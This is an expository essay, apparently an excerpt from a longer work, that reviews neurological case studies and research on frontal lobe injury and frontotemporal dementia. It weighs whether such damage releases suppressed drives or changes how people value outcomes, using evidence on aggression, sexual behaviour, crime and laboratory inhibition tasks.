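In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the case of a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had developed a sexual interest in children. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he began collecting pornography, including images of minors, in 2000 and later made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police and a court convicted him. He could have avoided prison by completing a treatment programme, but he failed it because he kept propositioning people there. The day before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a tumour the size of an egg. The University of Virginia reports that the tumour was in the right orbitofrontal cortex and that Burns and Swerdlow believed this was the first published case linking damage there with paedophilia.

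After surgeons removed the tumour, the behaviour stopped. He completed a treatment programme and eventually went home. About a year later the tumour partly grew back and he started collecting pornography again. The behaviour stopped again after a second operation.

Throughout this period the patient knew that what he was doing was wrong, according to Swerdlow, who added that the man thought there was nothing the matter with him. So his conduct did not come from ignorance of the rules. He told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else, but this could reflect a stronger drive as easily as weaker restraint.

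The man's behaviour came and went as the tumour grew, was removed, regrew and was removed again. This is very good evidence that the tumour caused the behaviour, because a coincidence would have had to happen several times. It is much weaker evidence about how the tumour caused it, because at least two explanations predict the same pattern. On the release hypothesis, he had always had the sexual interest, the tumour disabled the cortex that restrained it, and surgery let that cortex recover. Alternatively, the tumour may have changed how his brain valued sexual stimuli and so created a new urge, which disappeared when surgery relieved the pressure on his brain.

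It would help to know whether he still felt the urge after surgery and resisted it, or no longer felt it. CBS News reports that his urges subsided, which slightly suggests that the urge was new, and that he did not remember any abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. But he had strong legal and family reasons to say both things whether or not they were true. He also propositioned nurses and talked of sexually assaulting his landlady, so his behaviour was not limited to an interest in children. This suggests that his sexual drive or his restraint had changed in general, and that a specific hidden wish may not have been the main cause. Burns thought it possible that the tumour had released urges that were already there, but said "we just don't know".

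An older case shows that diseased tissue left in the brain can cause bad conduct. KM fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes, and developed severe epilepsy. He became violent, stubborn and destructive, and seemed to enjoy frightening his neighbours by pretending to be in a rage. When he was 27, the Montreal surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of each frontal lobe. Loring and Meador report that KM then became pleasant and considerate. He should have become worse if his violence had come simply from having too little frontal cortex. Six years later he was one of the more popular people in his village, and his relatives said he was his "old self". He also served in the army until a seizure ended his service.

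The psychologist Donald Hebb, who studied KM with Penfield, concluded that an abnormal area of brain can do more harm than a missing one. KM's case is direct evidence against the assumption that damage only takes something away. The operation removed the main source of his seizures, so it may have helped by calming the rest of his brain. The schoolteacher's tumour could likewise have disturbed the rest of the brain, though a tumour can also stop the tissue beneath it from working.

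### Damage in infancy

The adults in these cases had decades to learn how to behave before their brains were damaged. In 1999 Steven Anderson and others at the University of Iowa described two people whose frontal lobes were damaged before the age of two. A car ran over patient A when she was 15 months old, damaging the front and lower middle of both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed a tumour from patient B's right frontal lobe at the age of three months. Both seemed to recover completely, and both had stable homes, college-educated parents and siblings who behaved normally.

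A's parents first noticed trouble when she was three and punishment had little effect on her. As a teenager she stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and was violent, although her teachers thought her intelligent. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. B was less disruptive as a child and mostly lacked motivation, apart from brief explosions of anger. After he left school he spent his days watching television, ran up large debts, committed badly planned thefts and sometimes assaulted people. Neither of them showed any guilt.

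A and B had normal intelligence, but unlike EVR they also did badly on moral questions. They approached dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. Loring and Meador suggest this is because A and B had never acquired the social knowledge that EVR could still recall. The early damage also had worse effects on conduct. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 people whose injuries to the same part of the brain occurred in adulthood, and these people generally did not steal or attack others.

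The release hypothesis does not predict this difference. If the prefrontal cortex only held drives back, an adult who lost it should behave about as badly as someone who had never had it. The contrast suggests that it also helps a child learn from reward and punishment, and that much of what the child learns can survive later damage to it. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that adults have formed habits elsewhere in the brain that keep restraining them. That answer is reasonable, but it would mean that much of an adult's restraint lies outside the damaged area. Two patients are also a very small sample, and their injuries differed.

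### The Vietnam Head Injury Study

Larger groups give a better idea of how common such changes are. In *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression*, Grafman, Schwab and colleagues (1996) studied 279 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War and 57 uninjured veterans of similar age and education. Ten to fifteen years after the injuries, the researchers scanned the men's brains and sent questionnaires to people who knew them well, 70 per cent of them wives. Fifteen of the questions concerned aggression, from being easily annoyed to getting into fights. A man scored one point for each item that was true of him at least sometimes.

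Men with damage only to the orbitofrontal cortex, or only to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, scored higher on aggression than both the uninjured men and men with damage elsewhere in the brain. Damage to the anterior temporal lobes alone made no difference. Neither the total amount of brain tissue lost nor seizures predicted aggression.

Most of the aggression was verbal. According to their families, up to 60 per cent of the injured men were easily annoyed, and at least 20 per cent swore at people. Relatives reported physical violence, such as getting into fights, for at most 14 per cent of the men whose wounds were confined to the frontal lobes, compared with about 4 per cent of uninjured veterans. When Grafman and colleagues counted only what a man did "almost always", the groups of injured men no longer differed by wound location.

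The families' answers were important because the men with orbitofrontal wounds tended to be less aware of their aggression than their relatives were. This is a little like JS, who could not tell when he was making people angry, though the veterans' study did not test how well they recognised emotions.

Grafman and colleagues interpret the results as a kind of release. They propose that the frontal lobes store plans and social rules which, when active, inhibit more primitive reactions to provocation. On this view, a man who cannot access this knowledge reacts to whatever is in front of him. Blair and Cipolotti object that JS could access it, since he knew which acts society forbids. The veterans' data cannot settle the disagreement because they show where damage raises the risk of aggression, but not how it affected a man's thinking.

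### Mapping scattered injuries

Many injuries that precede aggression or crime are outside the orbitofrontal cortex. One possible reason is that distant parts of the brain work together, so injuries in different places can disturb the same network, much as closing either of two stations can disrupt the same railway line. Lesion network mapping can test this idea, and Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*.

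1. They searched the medical literature for patients who became aggressive after an injury to a limited part of the brain, and kept those whose published scans were clear enough to trace.
2. They traced each injury by hand onto a standard map of the brain.
3. They took scans of 1,000 healthy young adults lying at rest. In each healthy brain, they measured how activity in the area matching the injury rose and fell over time, and correlated it with activity everywhere else. Regions that rise and fall together count as connected.
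4. They averaged the 1,000 results to get one map for each patient, showing what the injured area is normally connected to.
5. They laid the patients' maps over one another to find connections that most of them shared.
6. They compared the result with maps for 716 injuries that had caused other symptoms, to check that the shared connections were specific to aggression.

Ryan Darby, Michael Fox and colleagues had already applied the method to crime in a 2018 paper. They found 17 patients whose antisocial behaviour clearly began after a brain injury. The injuries were in many different places but all mapped to the same network, and a further 23 cases with less certain timing gave similar results. The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) reports that this network is involved in moral decision-making in healthy people,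 but not in cognitive control. This fits the idea that patients weigh moral choices differently better than it fits the lost-brakes account, which predicts damage to the networks that stop a response. But the researchers inferred what the network does from studies of other people, and did not test these patients' moral decisions.

Dugré and Potvin (2022), in *The origins of evil*, point out a more basic limit of the method. Scans of healthy people show what an injured area used to be connected to, but not whether the rest of the brain reorganised afterwards. If that reorganisation caused the antisocial behaviour, the method would miss it. In Darby's 17 cases, the behaviour appeared an average of about nine years after the injury, which left plenty of time for the brain to reorganise.

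Dugré and Potvin mapped the same 17 injuries using 143 brain-imaging studies of people with antisocial behaviour. The amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex appeared again, but no region appeared in more than five of the 17 patients' maps. This makes a single "crime network" less convincing, but it does not refute Darby's result, because Dugré and Potvin used a different method and a lenient statistical threshold.

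Miller's team also found mixed results for aggression. They collected 61 injuries, the largest set so far. The frontal lobes were the most common site, with 23 cases, followed by the temporal lobes with 22. The 61 maps matched one another less closely than the maps in several earlier studies of this kind. A computer program then sorted them into two groups by similarity.

Most of the 47 injuries in the larger cluster were in places strongly connected to the ventromedial and orbitofrontal cortex. The cluster's network resembled one that earlier research had linked to disinhibition in bvFTD. The other 14 injuries were in places connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, and their network resembled the one for apathy in bvFTD. It also matched the map for akinetic mutism, in which a patient who is awake and not paralysed hardly speaks or moves. If aggression and loss of motivation can both follow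 damage to the same network, aggression after brain injury cannot always result simply from strong drives and weakened restraint.

But the names "disinhibition" and "motivation" come from comparing maps, not from watching patients. Two raters who read the case descriptions without knowing each patient's cluster found no reliable difference between the clusters in impulsiveness, irritability or remorse. In both clusters, most patients whose reports gave enough detail seemed to lash out on impulse rather than plan their attacks. The larger cluster's map also matched injuries that cause confabulation, the sincere telling of false memories, more closely than any of the other 21 conditions compared.

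Crime was more common in the larger cluster, where 25 of the 47 patients had committed one, than in the smaller cluster, where 5 of the 14 had. Miller and colleagues also note that the larger cluster's network closely resembles Darby's crime network. The resemblance is less impressive because 29 of the 61 patients had also been in Darby's study.

*Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who turned to crime after a brain injury were more likely than others to have damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres joining the orbitofrontal cortex to the front of the temporal lobe. The link was strongest for violent crime. Such damage might disconnect a person's social knowledge from their ability to value outcomes, while leaving both largely intact.

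### The patients nobody writes about

All the mapping studies start from published cases, and doctors tend to publish striking ones. An expert made this point about Darby's paper in comments on the website of the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with scientists' reactions. Doctors usually write up a single patient when they have found a link with a brain injury, and many patients with similar injuries and no such link have probably never been described.

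Suppose 1,000 people have injuries in the crime network and 20 of them later commit crimes. If doctors publish ten of those 20 cases and none of the other 980, every published case will link the injury to crime, although 98 per cent of the injured people never offended. Comparing the maps with those of injuries that cause other symptoms can show that the published offenders' injuries are in unusual places, but not how many people with injuries in those places offend. Fox himself said, "We don't yet know the predictive value of this approach".

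The way Miller's team gathered their cases adds to the problem. Nearly half of their patients had committed a crime, a higher proportion than anyone should expect in an ordinary clinic. For 11 of them, the original report did not describe the patient's behaviour, and the team included them because their crimes were violent. A clinician quoted in MDedge's *Aggression may follow moderate, severe TBI* says that "injury is not destiny" and that most people with brain injuries do not hurt anyone.

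The low rate of violence is also a problem for the release hypothesis. If everyone has violent drives and the orbitofrontal cortex restrains them, most of the veterans with wounds there should have become violent. One could reply that other parts of the brain still restrained most of them, or that only some of the men had strong aggressive drives. If the second reply is right, the men who fought after their injuries should have been more aggressive than the others before the war. Grafman and colleagues did not report that comparison. Miller and colleagues could not make it because the published cases describe patients' earlier behaviour so unevenly, and they recommend that future studies record aggression before and after an injury.

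## What appears and what disappears in frontotemporal dementia?

In behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, the damage spreads for years, whereas an injury usually damages the brain once. The family often cannot say when the disease began. Peet, Spina and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroimaging in Frontotemporal Dementia*, give an average age of onset of 58, which is early for a dementia. The disease is rare, and they estimate that 15 to 22 people in every 100,000 have it at any one time. On average, patients first see a specialist about three years after symptoms begin and die about eight years after onset.

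Doctors diagnose bvFTD mainly from a person's conduct. *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia* (Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues, 2011) sets out the standard criteria. A patient must be getting progressively worse and must show at least three of six features. These must persist or recur, so a single rude remark does not count. Most of them must also appear within about three years of onset. The diagnosis becomes "probable" if the patient also copes less well with daily life and a brain scan shows shrinkage or low activity in the frontal or anterior temporal lobes.

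Rascovsky and colleagues tested the criteria on the records of patients whose autopsies had confirmed the disease. In *Fourteen years later*, Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025) counted the same features in 110 patients at a specialist clinic in Sydney.

| Feature | What people notice | Rascovsky and colleagues | Piguet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy or inertia | The patient stops starting things and shows little interest | 84% | 89% |
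| Disinhibition | Bad manners, tactless remarks, rash acts | 76% | 81% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | Indifference to other people's feelings | 73% | 83% |
| Repetitive or ritualised behaviour | Tapping, hoarding, telling the same story again and again | 71% | 53% |
| Changed eating | Binges, new food preferences, putting inedible things in the mouth | 59% | 81% |
| Uneven test results | Poor planning and mental control, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared | 68% | 15% |

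The Sydney rates are partly circular, because patients had to show at least three of the features to join the group. Some of the patients also had a different disease, since eight of the 27 with autopsy results had the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease. Urso, Giannoni‐Luza and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, note that the diagnosis remains difficult because other conditions produce the same symptoms. The rates from Rascovsky and colleagues are more trustworthy on this point, because their group included people whom doctors had misdiagnosed with Alzheimer's during life.

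*Characterizing Sexual Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Ahmed, Kaizik and colleagues, 2015) describes a 52-year-old man whose case shows how the features can combine. After four years of changes, he could no longer manage money, ate in binges, had lost much of his empathy, and had almost no insight into any of this. He made sexual jokes to relatives and commented on women's bodies, which was unlike him. He had also started viewing online pornography, and he hid it so poorly that his family had to restrict the devices in the house.

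His wife also reported that he now seldom showed her affection, never started sex and never responded when she did, though he had always done all three before the illness. At first she thought the change came from depression, for which doctors had treated him. Without her report, he would sound like a man who had lost control of his sexual drive. A loss of restraint could explain the jokes, but it doesn't explain why he stopped wanting his wife.

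### Apathy and disinhibition in the same patient

Apathy is more common than disinhibition in both sets of figures, although disinhibition attracts more attention. Most patients must have both, because if 84 per cent of a group are apathetic and 76 per cent are disinhibited, at least 60 per cent are both. In the Sydney group the minimum is 70 per cent. Rascovsky and colleagues add that a patient may seem mainly apathetic or mainly disinhibited at first, but that the two usually coexist later.

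Piguet and colleagues suspect that disinhibition, loss of empathy and apathy share a biological cause, because only eight of the 110 patients had the first two without apathy. But chance alone would produce about eight. Only 12 patients lacked apathy, and if the symptoms were unrelated, about 67 per cent of those 12 would have both of the others, given that 81 per cent of all patients were disinhibited and 83 per cent had lost empathy. So the figures do not show whether a single fault causes all three symptoms or the disease separately damages several systems that lie close together.

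The combination of apathy and disinhibition makes it harder to see the typical patient as driven by strong urges. A woman with the disease might sit in a chair all day without starting any activity, yet take a biscuit from another person's plate when it comes within reach. She may well have lost some restraint, but if that restraint had been holding back a powerful drive for years, losing it should have made her get up and act on the drive.

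The disinhibition is also more selective than we would expect from a general loss of impulse control. *Person-Based Versus Generalized Impulsivity Disinhibition in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* compares 16 patients with bvFTD and 21 with early-onset Alzheimer's disease. According to their carers, the patients with bvFTD committed more breaches of social propriety and personal boundaries, but were no more impulsive in other respects than the patients with Alzheimer's. The groups were small, and Alzheimer's disease may itself make people impulsive, so the result doesn't show that general impulse control was intact in bvFTD. It does suggest that bvFTD stands out mainly for how patients treat other people.

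Patients do not always do badly on tests of mental ability. Fourteen of the 110 patients in Sydney showed no clear impairment in planning, memory or spatial skill, though all of them had serious changes in behaviour. EVR, the accountant who ruined himself after his operation, showed a similar gap between test results and conduct.

### Food

Patients with bvFTD often eat more while their sexual interest stays the same or falls. If the disease removed restraint and left everything else alone, their appetites should rise together. A man who could no longer resist cake should also find it harder to resist sex, drink and anything else that used to tempt him.

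Peet and colleagues list increased appetite, binge eating and new food preferences, often for carbohydrates. Families commonly notice a craving for sweet things. The diagnostic criteria also include heavier drinking and smoking among these changes, which are fairly specific to the disease. *Can Cognitive and Behavioural Disorders Differentiate Frontal Variant-Frontotemporal Dementia From Alzheimer's Disease* (Jenner, Reali and colleagues, 2006) compared patients with the frontal form of the disease and Alzheimer's patients whose dementia was equally severe. The two groups had similar total scores for behavioural symptoms, but eating problems and apathy were worse or more frequent in the frontal group. Their appetite for food had grown while they were losing interest in much else.

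Some of this fits the release hypothesis. Most people like cake and often decide not to have another slice, so a patient who keeps eating may simply have stopped refusing. A change in what someone likes is harder for it to explain. If a man who never cared for sweets begins to crave them, he has acquired a preference, but the hypothesis implies that he had it all along. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research implicating the hypothalamus in the changes of appetite and food preference in bvFTD. Damage there could strengthen or redirect the drive to eat without weakening restraint.

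In severe cases, patients put inedible objects such as soap in their mouths and sometimes swallow them. They are very unlikely to have spent their lives resisting a wish to do so. Their behaviour is closer to that of Klüver and Bucy's monkeys, which could not tell food from other objects by sight.

The available evidence doesn't show how often each of these changes occurs. The rates of 59 and 81 per cent cover patients with any of them, so a patient who started eating biscuits would count the same as one who chewed napkins.

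### Sex

Marked hypersexuality is rare. *Frontal Pole Hypometabolism Linked to Reduced Prosocial Sexual Behaviors in Frontotemporal Dementia* cites a comparison in which six of 47 patients with bvFTD became hypersexual and none of 58 patients with Alzheimer's disease did. All six wanted sex far more often than before the illness, actively looked for it, and became aroused by things that had not previously excited them. One woman, whose disease had begun mainly in the right anterior temporal lobe, became aroused when someone touched her palms. The clinicians who reported these cases concluded that the patients' sexual drive itself had changed, which seems right. The release of an existing desire might explain why a patient sought more sex, but not why a touch on the palm had become exciting.

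Ahmed and colleagues interviewed the partners of 49 patients, 21 with bvFTD, 11 with semantic dementia and 17 with Alzheimer's disease. The partners rated how often the patient showed affection, initiated sex and responded to it, now and before the illness. They also reported any new sexual interests.

In the bvFTD group, more than 90 per cent of partners reported changes in how often the patient started sex or responded to it, the great majority of them decreases. Fewer than half of the partners in the other two groups did. At the time of the interviews, 82 per cent of the patients with bvFTD seldom or never responded when their partner made an advance, compared with 44 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease and 10 per cent of those with semantic dementia. Four in five patients with bvFTD had also become less affectionate.

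New sexual behaviour was much less common. Six of the 21 patients with bvFTD had become childish or disinhibited about sex. Three had developed an interest in pornography, voyeurism, chat lines or prostitutes, and two had become interested in another person. These patients had also lost interest in their partners.

Sex with a partner can decline for reasons other than a loss of sexual drive. A wife who has become her husband's carer may stop making advances, and a man who no longer understands what his wife would like may stop courting her while still feeling desire. *Frontal Pole Hypometabolism* partly addresses this problem by separately scoring sexual interest, inappropriate sexual behaviour, and romance, such as saying "I love you" or planning a dinner. Carers, nearly all of them spouses, rated 30 patients with frontotemporal dementia, most of whom had the behavioural variant.

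| Change since before the illness | Patients out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Less romantic behaviour | 25 |
| More inappropriate sexual behaviour | 14 |
| Less sexual interest | 11 |
| More sexual interest | 3 |

At least 11 of the 14 patients who behaved more inappropriately had therefore shown no increase in sexual interest. This is good evidence that a stronger sexual drive is not the usual cause of such behaviour. The finding is consistent with the lost-brakes account, since a man with the same desires as before may now say aloud what he used to keep to himself. But it could also be that patients no longer know that a remark is offensive, or know it and don't mind. On average, the change in sexual interest was no different from that in healthy people of similar age.

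The loss of romance may have a separate cause. Patients who had lost more of it had lower activity in part of the right frontal pole, at the front of the brain. Other research has linked this area with working out what people think and feel. One wife wrote that her husband now cared only about his own needs and could not consider anyone else's. The scans showed no comparable link for inappropriate sexual behaviour.

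Ahmed and colleagues found that, of the various kinds of sexual misconduct, only childish behaviour about sex was worse in more disinhibited patients. A new interest in pornography or in another person did not track general disinhibition, as it should have if these patients had simply lost their restraint. Two of the three patients who turned to pornography, prostitutes or the like showed no disinhibited behaviour about sex, though with only three patients a real link could easily go undetected. Affection and sex declined more in patients with less motivation and more repetitive behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that some patients may neglect sex because other urges, such as eating, absorb them.

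Doctors probably came to think of bvFTD as a disease of excessive sexuality because earlier studies searched medical notes for reports of hypersexual behaviour and did not look for reduced sexual behaviour. Families are also more likely to call the clinic when a grandfather gropes a visitor than when a husband stops kissing his wife.

### Lawbreaking

Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, pooled 14 studies of criminal behaviour in people with dementia and related diseases. The average rate was 52.8 per cent in bvFTD, 34.7 per cent in the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia (largely the same condition as semantic dementia) and 12.3 per cent in Alzheimer's disease. The semantic variant begins in the temporal lobes, so its high rate suggests that losing frontal control is not the only cause of criminal behaviour.

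Schroeter and colleagues counted any behaviour that harms people, animals or property, and included public urination and indecent exposure, so these figures do not mean that half of all patients with bvFTD are criminals in the ordinary sense. The studies they pooled covered homicide threats, fare evasion, speeding and refusing to pay a bill. Few of the people counted would have faced a judge. Only 339 of the 236,360 people in the 14 studies were recorded as having bvFTD, while 94 per cent had Alzheimer's disease.

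The contrast between the diseases is more reliable than the rates. Schroeter and colleagues also compared the diseases within studies that used the same method for both. In those studies, the odds of criminal behaviour were about eight times as high in bvFTD as in Alzheimer's disease, and the results were very similar across studies.

A Swedish study gives a better idea of what the patients did. For *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease With Criminal and Socially Inappropriate Behavior* (2019), Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues read the complete medical records of 220 people whose diagnosis had been confirmed by autopsy, and noted acts that broke the law or could have led to legal trouble. They left out physical aggression, which they had studied separately.

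| Behaviour that reached a criminal level | Frontotemporal dementia (119 patients) | Alzheimer's disease (101 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 50 | 15 |
| Traffic offences | 22 | 2 |
| Theft | 16 | 2 |
| Sexual advances | 11 | 2 |
| Mismanaging money | 8 | 0 |
| Public urination or defecation | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as threats, vandalism, fire-setting and stalking | 26 | 13 |

Of the 50 people with frontotemporal dementia who broke the law, 41 did so more than once. Only 18 of the 119 had contact with the police because of criminal behaviour. The researchers knew each patient's diagnosis when they read the notes, and doctors who suspected frontotemporal dementia may have asked more questions about misconduct. The true difference in criminal behaviour between the diseases could therefore be somewhat smaller.

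The rate of lawbreaking also varied widely within frontotemporal dementia. It was 42 per cent overall, but 14 per cent among patients whose brains contained abnormal deposits of the protein tau and 59 per cent among the others. Liljegren and colleagues think the location of the damage matters more than the protein. Many of the patients with tau deposits had diseases that damage structures deep in the middle of the brain, while in the others the damage was mostly in the cortex.

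Schroeter and colleagues describe a Finnish study in which Talaslahti and colleagues matched the medical records of about 90,000 people with the national police register. In the four years before diagnosis, both people with frontotemporal dementia and people with Alzheimer's disease committed more crimes than the general population. Ginters and colleagues followed the same group after diagnosis and found that crime fell by as much as half. Women with frontotemporal dementia offended about as often as other women, and the remaining groups of patients offended less than the general population.

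Recorded crime may have fallen because relatives took away the car keys and the bank card, or because patients became too apathetic or disabled to get into trouble. Either is more likely than a recovery of restraint, which presumably didn't happen because the disease only gets worse. The police may also have stopped recording minor offences once they knew about the dementia. The Swedish records give this last explanation some support. More than half of the patients who broke the law there first did so in the second half of their illness, when many would have been living in places where staff deal with a theft or a threat themselves. The fall in recorded crime is therefore weak evidence that the patients' behaviour had improved or that their drives had faded.

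### What the acts suggest about motive

Most of the offences were minor, and most of the offenders had no earlier criminal record. Traffic violations and small thefts need no strong motive. A driver who runs a red light has not usually longed to do it, and a shopper who pockets a chocolate bar may have wanted only the chocolate, and only briefly. If brain damage had released long-suppressed wishes, we would expect more acts that took effort and served a lasting aim.

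Many of the acts also seem to have been unplanned, and patients often made little attempt to hide them. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the disease removes only a person's scruples, because a man with no scruples about stealing still has good reason not to get caught. If he steals in full view of the shopkeeper, he has probably also stopped expecting other people to object, or stopped caring whether they do.

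Forensic experts sometimes treat the risk of being caught that an offender takes as a sign of uncontrolled impulse. *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia* describes a retired tradesman in his seventies, with a neurological illness, who twice sexually assaulted boys in public places where people were very likely to notice. The experts drew that conclusion about him, but they also found him completely unaware that what he had done was serious or illegal. Someone who didn't understand this might take the same risk even if he could control his impulses.

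Several of the Swedish patients with frontotemporal dementia did understand that their behaviour was wrong and could say so when asked, but they carried on and found excuses for it. *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk* attributes this pattern to damaged inhibitory circuits in the orbitofrontal cortex and nearby regions, though faulty valuation would explain it just as well. These patients show that not every offender with the disease has forgotten the rules.

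Some of the acts in the Swedish records took persistence. Patients stalked people, bought run-down houses and resold them at a heavy loss, and blackmailed younger relatives. The blackmail at least had an ordinary motive, since the patients needed money to cover their debts. But those debts may well have come from the reckless spending that the disease caused, so the motive may also have been new.

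Patients may plan or conceal their acts more often than it seems. Medical notes record what relatives and nurses noticed, so a theft that a patient planned well and kept secret would not appear in them. Such thefts would be most likely early in the disease, when patients can still plan and nobody is yet watching them.

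## Does the frontal cortex hold drives back, or does it do something else?

A patient who steals a chocolate bar may be unable to stop himself or may see no reason to stop, and it is hard to tell which by watching him. Researchers have tried to separate the abilities involved with laboratory tasks.

### Stopping a response

In a stop-signal task, a person presses a button as fast as possible whenever an arrow appears. On some trials a tone follows the arrow, and the person must cancel a press already under way. In a go/no-go task, the person presses a button for every picture except one. Patients with bvFTD do badly on both tasks, according to Rouse and colleagues, so the disease does damage inhibitory control in the narrow sense.

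JS could not help saying "ship" on the Hayling test, which requires people to withhold an obvious word. Santillo, Lundblad and colleagues (2016), in *Grey and White Matter Clinico-Anatomical Correlates of Disinhibition in Neurodegenerative Disease*, gave the test to 12 patients with bvFTD, 25 healthy people, and nine patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a related disease that causes more apathy than disinhibition. The median error score was 23 in bvFTD, 7 in progressive supranuclear palsy and 4.5 in the healthy group. However, the test does not cleanly separate patients from healthy people, since the best patient with bvFTD scored 5 and the worst healthy person scored 20.

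It is much less clear that such scores predict how somebody treats other people. Santillo and colleagues also asked carers about impulsiveness, poor judgement, excessive joking and similar behaviour in daily life. Worse ratings and higher error scores were both associated with damage to some of the same fibre bundles, including the right uncinate fasciculus, which has been implicated in crime after brain injury. This is only indirect evidence of a link, because the researchers compared each measure with the scans but did not report whether the patients who made the most errors also behaved worst.

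Inhibition may not be a single ability. In healthy people, inhibition scores on the Hayling and Stroop tests are unrelated. CLA, JS's comparison patient, failed both tests but did not behave badly.

The best candidate for a brake in the brain is the right inferior frontal gyrus, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Wood and Worthington (2017), in *Neurobehavioral Abnormalities Associated with Executive Dysfunction after Traumatic Brain Injury*, review evidence that damage there disrupts inhibition and that stimulating it can make people less impulsive. But Rouse and colleagues report that damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes usually doesn't cause severe disinhibition, though it should if social restraint depended mainly on this brake. The severe social disturbance that follows orbitofrontal damage does not appear in patients with damage confined to the upper outer part, or in stroke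 patients who have damage in the lower outer part and trouble using the meanings of words. This is good evidence against the simplest lost-brakes account, although strokes that impair language are usually on the left, the opposite side from the proposed brake.

Wood and Worthington also argue that many disinhibited acts are not impulsive. Swearing that workmates tolerate may be offensive at a family meal, and a man who swears there may have misjudged the setting. He could do this slowly and deliberately, in which case he would perform normally on a test of his ability to stop an action.

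### Using whatever is at hand

Some patients respond so readily to their surroundings that they do not seem to need a drive to act. The French neurologist François Lhermitte described this in 1983 and called it utilisation behaviour. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) explain in *Utilization Behavior* that he showed the patient an everyday object, such as a glass, and then moved it within reach of the patient's hand. A healthy person would probably ask what to do with it, but these patients took it and used it. According to *Sense of agency in health and disease*, a patient might put on a pair of spectacles lying in front of him, then a second pair on top of the first. The release of a suppressed drive does not seem to explain this behaviour well.

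Lhermitte thought that the frontal lobes normally inhibit activity in the parietal lobes, which help to guide the hands towards objects, and that the injury had released this activity. Tim Shallice and his colleagues proposed a more detailed explanation, in which the sight of scissors activates a well-learned routine for cutting, and a supervisory system in the frontal lobes strengthens or weakens such routines to suit what the person is trying to do. If that system fails, the object in view can set off its routine unopposed. The routines can be elaborate. When doctors took a former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes into a lecture room with a board and pens, he began to give them a lesson.

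A patient who is handed an object in a clinic may think they are being told to use it, so Shallice's team left objects on the desk while the patient was busy with another task. Besnard and colleagues later tried several methods on 60 neurological patients, 30 of whom had frontal damage. None of the 60 used an object that was lying nearby. Of the 30 with frontal damage, three used objects that the examiner presented to them, and 12 used objects that suddenly appeared while they were describing everyday activities. In two studies, about 80 per cent of patients with frontotemporal dementia showed the behaviour and nobody with Alzheimer's disease did, but another team never saw it in either group. It is therefore uncertain how much ordinary disinhibition works in this way.

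Iaccarino and colleagues add that patients with utilisation behaviour can score normally on inhibition tests such as the Stroop. When challenged, the patients say that they wanted to do what they did. But a patient who explains an act by a wish may have made up the wish afterwards, and this applies to the other cases too.

Capture by the surroundings could easily explain why a patient eats a biscuit left within reach. But it is a poor explanation of stalking, or of a trip across town to buy sweets, because the object is not there to trigger the act.

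### When a choice stops paying

Reversal learning tests whether someone can give up a choice that used to be right. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes the first such experiment, on macaques.

1. The monkey sees two pictures, and choosing one of them brings a reward.
2. Once the monkey reliably chooses that picture, the experimenter moves the reward to the other one.
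3. The monkey has to work out that the rule has changed, and the experimenter goes on to reverse it again and again.

Healthy macaques soon switched and got faster with practice, whereas macaques whose orbitofrontal cortex had been destroyed took much longer to switch and hardly improved.

People with orbitofrontal damage have similar trouble. They learn the original choice normally but are slow to reverse it, according to *Dissociable and Paradoxical Roles of Rat Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex*. *Learning to Change* explains that the human version, which uses money, is harder because either picture can win or lose on any one trial, so the player has to notice that one has begun to lose more overall. Rouse and colleagues report that patients fail although they understand the rules, and that those with worse scores are more disinhibited in daily life. This links test performance to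 conduct more directly than the stopping tasks have. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, adds that such patients are also poor at recognising emotion in faces and voices, so they may miss the frowns that lead most people to change their behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how to explain the reversal failure. On one theory, the orbitofrontal cortex inhibits the old choice, so an animal without it cannot stop choosing the old picture. On another, it tracks what each picture is currently worth, so an animal without it goes on treating the old picture as valuable. The reversal task cannot easily distinguish them because both predict the same mistake.

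An experiment with food distinguishes the two explanations better. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes how monkeys first learn which objects go with a favourite food and which with a food they like less. The experimenter then lets them eat as much of the favourite as they want. Afterwards, healthy monkeys usually pick the objects that go with the other food, while monkeys with damage to the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex usually keep picking the objects that go with the favourite.

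Murray and colleagues ran a version in which they temporarily switched off parts of this region. When they switched off the rear part before the meal, the monkeys later chose badly, but when they switched it off after the meal, just before the choice, the monkeys chose normally. If the rear part held back the old choice, the monkeys should have needed it when choosing. It seems instead to register that the food has lost its value. The front part showed the opposite pattern, so it might either retrieve the new value or hold back the old choice. A monkey may therefore reach for food it is already full of without its appetite having grown. The same could be true of some patients who keep eating long after a meal should have satisfied them.

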